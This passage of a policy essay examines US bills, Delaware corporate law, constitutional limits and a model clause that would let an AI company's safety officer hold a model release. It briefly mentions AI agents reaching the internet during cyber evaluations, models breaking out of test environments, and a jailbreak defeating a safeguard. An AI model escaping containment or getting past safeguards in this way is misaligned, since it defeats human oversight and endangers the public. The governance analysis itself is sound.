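The FRONTIER Act would limit political misuse by requiring written reasons, an expiry date and notice to Congress within three days. An order under the Act would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could give a different reason, such as foreign espionage, and use export controls again. The Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will, would hold the final authority.

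Private assessors might be harder for a president to influence, though Sexton warns that they could become rubber stamps for the companies paying them. Gottheimer objects that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. Even with these problems, an outside assessor could supply the evidence and an official or judge could give the order to stop a model.

Another objection to government approval is that it could be too slow. Developers release models every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to make a decision. Critics also fear that slowing American developers would make them less competitive, The Standard reported. These objections are stronger against a system that makes every model wait for approval than against an emergency order, which affects one model and expires unless renewed.

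A shutdown can itself cause harm if hospitals or power companies depend on the model. The AI Kill Switch Act would direct officials to consider this risk and graduated measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. OpenAI had planned a similar fallback for GPT-4o. An order is easier to issue on uncertain evidence if it leaves customers with a working service.

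### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. The AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027.

The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee in July with three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing *Politico*, reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement.

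The American AI Security Act was before the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. Casar's bill was before the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee, and Sanders's was before the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic's proposal and the one from Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz were still drafts.

Any bill that does not pass by 3 January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so sponsors of stricter bills will have more control over the agenda. They will still need Republican votes to reach the 60 usually required to end debate in the Senate, and many more to override a presidential veto.

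## What a law giving safety teams these powers would have to say

The bills before Congress rely on officials or judges to stop a model. Researchers have proposed stronger bodies inside AI companies, but most of these would keep the board better informed without the power to stop anything.

### Bodies that advise and bodies that decide

Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI developers need internal auditors who report to the board, like those at banks. The head of risk tells directors how dangerous a model is, and the head of audit tells them how much to trust that assessment. Auditors could sit in on discussions of test results, challenge convenient interpretations and check whether the company follows its safety framework. They could also take confidential reports from staff, so that whoever wrote the Friday memo could reach the directors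 without going through the chief executive.

The auditors could not delay a launch themselves. If they found a serious flaw in a risk assessment, they would report it to the board, which might order staff to redo the assessment. Schuett thinks this could have delayed GPT-4 by weeks or months beyond the six months OpenAI spent on safety before releasing it. He concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and advanced AI.

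*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out what auditors could examine: the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), or the company's governance, including who may override a release decision. Findings about the model go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around its safeguards. The paper cites an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days, so a developer on that schedule would release about three models between annual audits. More frequent audits would catch more problems but would also interrupt the staff who build and test the models, and the auditors would still only advise the board.

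Stix and colleagues propose that a team of employees test each advanced system before anyone else in the company uses it, and report to a separate oversight board of independent experts or government officials. The board would decide whether the company could use the system internally, who could have access and for what purpose. It could review usage daily and have software lock out anyone who broke the rules. But Stix and colleagues address their proposal to companies, and they warn that such a board could fail if others can disband or overrule it. The board's decision would also come too late to prevent harm during the first tests.

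Under the EU's medicines directive of 2001, a manufacturer may not release a batch of medicine until a named Qualified Person certifies that it made and checked the batch as the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation require. Every manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person, with a relevant degree and practical experience. The manufacturer must tell the regulator immediately if it replaces this person unexpectedly, and national law may allow the regulator to suspend a Qualified Person who faces proceedings for neglecting the job.

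Every batch of medicine needs a Qualified Person's signature, so a Qualified Person cannot do what MoneyGram's compliance chief did and avoid a decision by doing nothing. But the job is narrower than an AI safety officer's would be. A regulator has already decided that the medicine's benefits justify its risks, and the Qualified Person checks that the batch matches what the regulator approved. No regulator has approved a specification for a frontier model, so the safety officer would have to judge the risk as well as check conformity.

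### Can a Delaware company bind its own board?

A developer could give its safety officer a veto without waiting for a law, but it would be hard to stop a later board from revoking the veto.

A charter provision is harder to remove than a board resolution. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* lets a company's certificate of incorporation (its charter) give the board's powers to another person, so a charter could require the safety officer's consent to every release. Amending a charter normally takes a board proposal and a stockholder vote, so management could not remove this requirement alone, but the directors and stockholders could together.

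A contract is another possibility. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code lets a company contract with current or prospective stockholders despite the board's general authority. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2024) explains that the company may agree not to take specified actions, or to take them only with the consent of a named person or body. The company need not honour a term that contradicts its charter or that Delaware law would not allow in a charter. OpenAI's non-profit owns shares in the company, so the unpublished contract behind its safety committee's approval right looks like the kind this section permits.

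Delaware's legislature added the section in 2024 because of a lawsuit over the investment bank Moelis & Company. The bank had agreed to get its founder's approval for many important decisions, and the Court of Chancery held that this unlawfully displaced the board. The amendment authorised such agreements from 1 August 2024 but did not apply to pending cases, so the litigation continued (DLA Piper, 2026).

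The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling on 20 January 2026 (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). It held that the pension fund had challenged the agreement too late. The decision depended on whether the agreement was void, meaning it never had legal effect, or voidable, meaning it stood unless someone challenged it in time. The Delaware Court of Chancery had treated terms that violated section 141(a) on their face as incurably void, so the fund's delay did not bar its challenge. According to Reed Smith's *Moelis reversed*, the Supreme Court considered the agreement voidable at most, because the bank could have reached the same result lawfully, for example by amending its charter.

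In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance*, decided on 30 June 2026, the Court of Chancery approved a class-action settlement and examined how the Supreme Court's ruling affects other areas of Delaware law, according to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void* (2026).

These rulings make an old safety contract harder to attack, because a stockholder who dislikes it cannot wait years to sue. But the company can still end the contract if the stockholder who signed it agrees. A charity with a safety mission might refuse, but an investor waiting to sell shares probably would not. A statute avoids this problem because no charter, contract or board vote can authorise a company to break the law.

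### When a private person holds public power

A statute raises a constitutional question because a safety officer is a private employee, and the private nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress can let private parties exercise government power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set hours and wages for everyone else in the industry. The Court objected that some companies were regulating their own competitors.

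Private bodies can still help an agency that makes the final decision. In 1940 the Court upheld a later coal law under which producers proposed prices and a federal commission approved or changed them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a telecommunications subsidy that relied on a private company's financial projections, because the federal regulator remained in charge.

A law requiring a developer to obey its own safety officer should raise less difficulty than the coal law of 1936, because Congress would set the rule and the officer would have no power over competitors. The company would also choose the officer, just as an airline hires the dispatcher who must agree to each flight before it leaves. A law that let an outside assessor stop a developer would raise more difficulty, particularly if the assessor also worked for the developer's rivals. The FRONTIER Act avoids this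 problem by having the assessor refer the danger to the Commerce Secretary, who makes the decision.

The more a law shields the officer from the company's control, the more the officer looks like a private person with public power rather than the company's own agent. Letting the board overrule the officer, or giving a public authority the final decision on any long delay, weakens the veto but strengthens the legal case for it. No court has ruled on such a clause for AI, so this is a forecast based on other industries.

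### Hearings and free speech

The Constitution also requires fair procedure when the government takes away something valuable. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how this requirement would apply to a law that restricts the release of models. A court would weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistaken decision and the burden that more procedure would place on the government. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after a crash without first considering whether the driver might be at fault. A developer could likewise argue for a hearing before it loses permission to release a model.

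Courts make an exception for emergencies, and since 1908 they have let officials seize spoiled food before hearing from the owner. Mark and Scher expect the same reasoning to cover an imminent danger from AI, provided the government has evidence of it. A short hold by the company's own officer may not count as government action, although a judge could decide that it does if a statute makes the hold binding. The safest course is to let the company respond within days, and to offer it a formal hearing either before or very soon after a regulator extends the hold.

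Blocking a release could also restrict speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and the text that a person produces with a model, but probably not a model's weights, which nobody reads as a message. The Supreme Court had not decided any of these questions when they wrote.

If a court found that a release rule restricts speech, it would probably treat the rule like a licensing scheme. Such schemes can be lawful, but they need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must justify each refusal.

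The reason for the stop would affect how strong the government's case must be. If a model is held because it breaks out of test environments, the hold concerns conduct, and the government would need to show a substantial link to an important public interest. A court might require a compelling interest and a rule no broader than necessary for a hold on a model that gives instructions for culturing a pathogen, because that hold concerns the information the model provides. The Friday memo falls into this second, harder category.

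Mark and Scher still think the government could win. They point to a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways to settle disputes, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. They also acknowledge that courts may find some AI risks too speculative. They wrote in September 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face, which a government lawyer could now cite as a real example of loss of control.

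### A model clause

A clause that takes account of these limits, and of what happened in other industries, might read as follows.

1. The safety officer may hold any training run, evaluation, internal use or release of a covered model for up to 72 hours. The officer must have reasonable grounds to believe that going ahead would create a serious risk of mass casualties, major damage or loss of control. The officer may not repeat a hold on the same evidence.
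2. The officer must order a hold if a model reaches an outside network without permission, or if a safeguard that the company's safety framework requires fails a test. Staff who learn of either event must tell the officer immediately.
3. The officer sends written reasons to the chief executive, the board's safety committee and the regulator at the same time. Nobody may edit them.
4. During a hold, nobody may continue the activity or order anyone else to do so, except to make the model safer or preserve evidence.
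5. The committee, made up of independent directors, hears the officer and the chief executive within the 72 hours. It may lift the hold, narrow it or extend it by up to 30 days. To lift it, a majority must sign reasons that answer the officer's, and the regulator must receive them before the activity resumes.
6. If the committee does not decide in time, the hold lasts until seven days after it began and then expires.
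7. The regulator may extend a hold, or restore one that the committee has lifted, for up to 30 days at a time. It must give written reasons and offer a hearing within ten days. The company may go to court, where the regulator must justify the order.
8. The company may remove the officer only with the consent of most of its independent directors and after 30 days' notice to the regulator. It may not punish the officer for a hold, including by cutting the safety team's budget. For a year after a hold, the company must prove that any action against the officer had another cause. The officer is not liable for a hold ordered in good faith.

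### The Monday release under the clause

Suppose the developer plans to launch at 9 a.m. on Monday, and the safety officer learns of the jailbreak at 5 p.m. on Friday. If the company's framework requires the safeguard that failed, the officer must order a hold. This duty reduces some of the pressure on the officer, because the chief executive cannot accuse the officer of excessive caution. The hold runs until 5 p.m. on Monday, eight hours after the planned launch.

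The committee meets by video on Saturday. The officer presents the tester's transcript and asks for three weeks to repair the safeguard and test it again. The chief executive replies that textbooks contain the same information and that customers are waiting. The directors could extend the hold by 21 days. They could also narrow it, so that the company can launch on time with the model's biology answers switched off, or offer an earlier version in the meantime.

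If the directors side with the chief executive on Sunday, a majority of them must sign an explanation of why the failed safeguard does not matter. The regulator then has the officer's reasons and the directors' reasons. The launch can go ahead at 9 a.m. on Monday unless the regulator restores the hold first.

The clause is weakest here, because a regulator with nobody on duty on Sunday would read the papers too late. A law could require the company to wait another 24 hours after the regulator receives the directors' reasons. This would be especially worthwhile if the company planned to let people download the model.

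If too few directors can be reached to hold a meeting, the hold continues until 5 p.m. the following Friday. The seven-day limit is a compromise between two existing approaches. A British bank may make a payment if the National Crime Agency does not answer in time, while a Swedish safety stop continues until an inspector decides. Ending this hold after 72 hours would reward directors for ignoring calls, but letting it run indefinitely would give one employee a permanent veto, which courts might also find harder to accept.

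The same clause would have applied to OpenAI's cyber evaluations in the summer of 2026, although the company was not about to launch anything. It would have required staff to tell the safety officer once they knew agents had reached the internet, and required the officer to pause the evaluation.

### How large the penalty must be

The clause still needs a sanction for a company that launches during a hold. A company that cares only about money will obey if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what it would gain by disobeying.

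A hypothetical developer has revenue of $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day. Its new model will raise revenue by 10 per cent as soon as it is released, so a 30-day delay costs $10 million a day, or $300 million in total. Three penalties, modelled on those in current laws and bills, compare with that sum as follows.

| Penalty for launching during the hold | Amount | Chance of paying above which obeying is cheaper |
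|---|---|---|
| A single fine of $1 million | $1 million | None, since even a certain fine is too small |
| $20 million a day for 30 days | $600 million | 50% |
| 3% of annual turnover | $1.095 billion | 27% |

The developer would earn back the $1 million fine in less than two and a half hours. The daily fine is always twice this company's daily gain, so the threshold stays at 50 per cent however long the violation lasts. A company twice the size would gain $20 million a day, the same amount as the daily fine, so the fine would deter it only if payment were certain. A fine set as a percentage of turnover grows with the company, which is a good reason to prefer it.

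These figures treat the delayed revenue as lost for good, though some customers would buy a month later. They also count revenue rather than profit. If half the extra revenue went on computing and other costs, the gain would fall to $150 million, and the thresholds to 25 per cent and 14 per cent. The figures also leave out damage to the company's reputation, which would make defiance less attractive.

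Underestimating the company's gain could be a larger error. If launching before a competitor were worth another $1 billion in future business, the company would gain $1.3 billion by breaking the hold, and even a 3 per cent fine that was sure to be imposed would not deter it. For such cases the law would need a sanction that money cannot offset, such as an order to withdraw the model or personal penalties for the executives responsible, as in British banking.

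The chance that a developer is fined for launching during a hold depends on detection, proof and the regulator's willingness to act. Requiring the officer to report every hold to the regulator makes detection nearly certain, because the regulator would know that a hold was in force at launch. Reporting takes almost no effort and could deter violations more than doubling the fine would.

### Wrongful holds, captured officers and unused powers

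Some holds will turn out to be mistakes. A 72-hour hold would cost the same hypothetical developer $30 million. If the officer ordered ten and only one prevented a harmful release, the ten would cost $300 million, a large sum but less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that several of the bills treat as catastrophic. Nobody knows what share of holds would be mistaken. If only one in a hundred were useful, the hundred would cost $3 billion, and the company could fairly object. The ban on repeating a hold without new evidence and the committee's power to lift one quickly are meant to limit that cost.

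An officer who never orders a hold is harder to detect. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole draw a useful distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority often belongs to whoever has the information. In their model, a superior who knows too little to choose will follow a subordinate's recommendation, as long as the two have reasonably similar interests.

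An adviser with good evidence and the board's trust can have a great deal of influence without a veto. As a simplified example, suppose the directors understand a dangerous test result for themselves 20 per cent of the time, and the safety officer understands it 80 per cent of the time, independently of the directors. The officer is then the only one who understands the result in 64 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8). The board has the formal authority, but in those cases the directors would normally follow the officer's advice.

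If product managers run the tests and pass only reassuring results to the safety officer, the chief executive has the real authority, even if the law lets the officer hold a release. Similarly, OpenAI's directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman but said they had struggled to learn what the company was doing. The law therefore also has to give the officer direct access to test results, computing power to repeat the tests, and staff who can interpret the results.

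Aghion and Tirole also found that a superior who often overrules a subordinate weakens the subordinate's motive to gather information. A safety officer who expects the committee to lift every hold may stop looking for reasons to order one. Because nobody can reverse the 72-hour hold without a hearing, the officer has a reason to look for evidence. They also point out that a superior who hands over authority loses control when the two disagree. The committee's review limits that loss to a few days.

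Even a well-informed officer may be captured, coming to share management's interest in launching. The law could require the regulator to approve each appointment, as British regulators do for senior bankers, and bar the company from paying the officer in shares or linking their bonus to sales. An officer could still want to be liked by colleagues or hope for a better job in the company later.

Legislators could make inaction more visible by requiring the officer to sign a certificate before each release, as the Qualified Person does. The certificate would state that the model had passed the tests in the company's framework and that the officer knew of no ground for a hold. An officer who had seen the Friday transcript and signed anyway would leave a false statement on record. The internal auditors whom Schuett proposes could then compare a sample of certificates with the test results and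 report to the board any release that the officer should have held.
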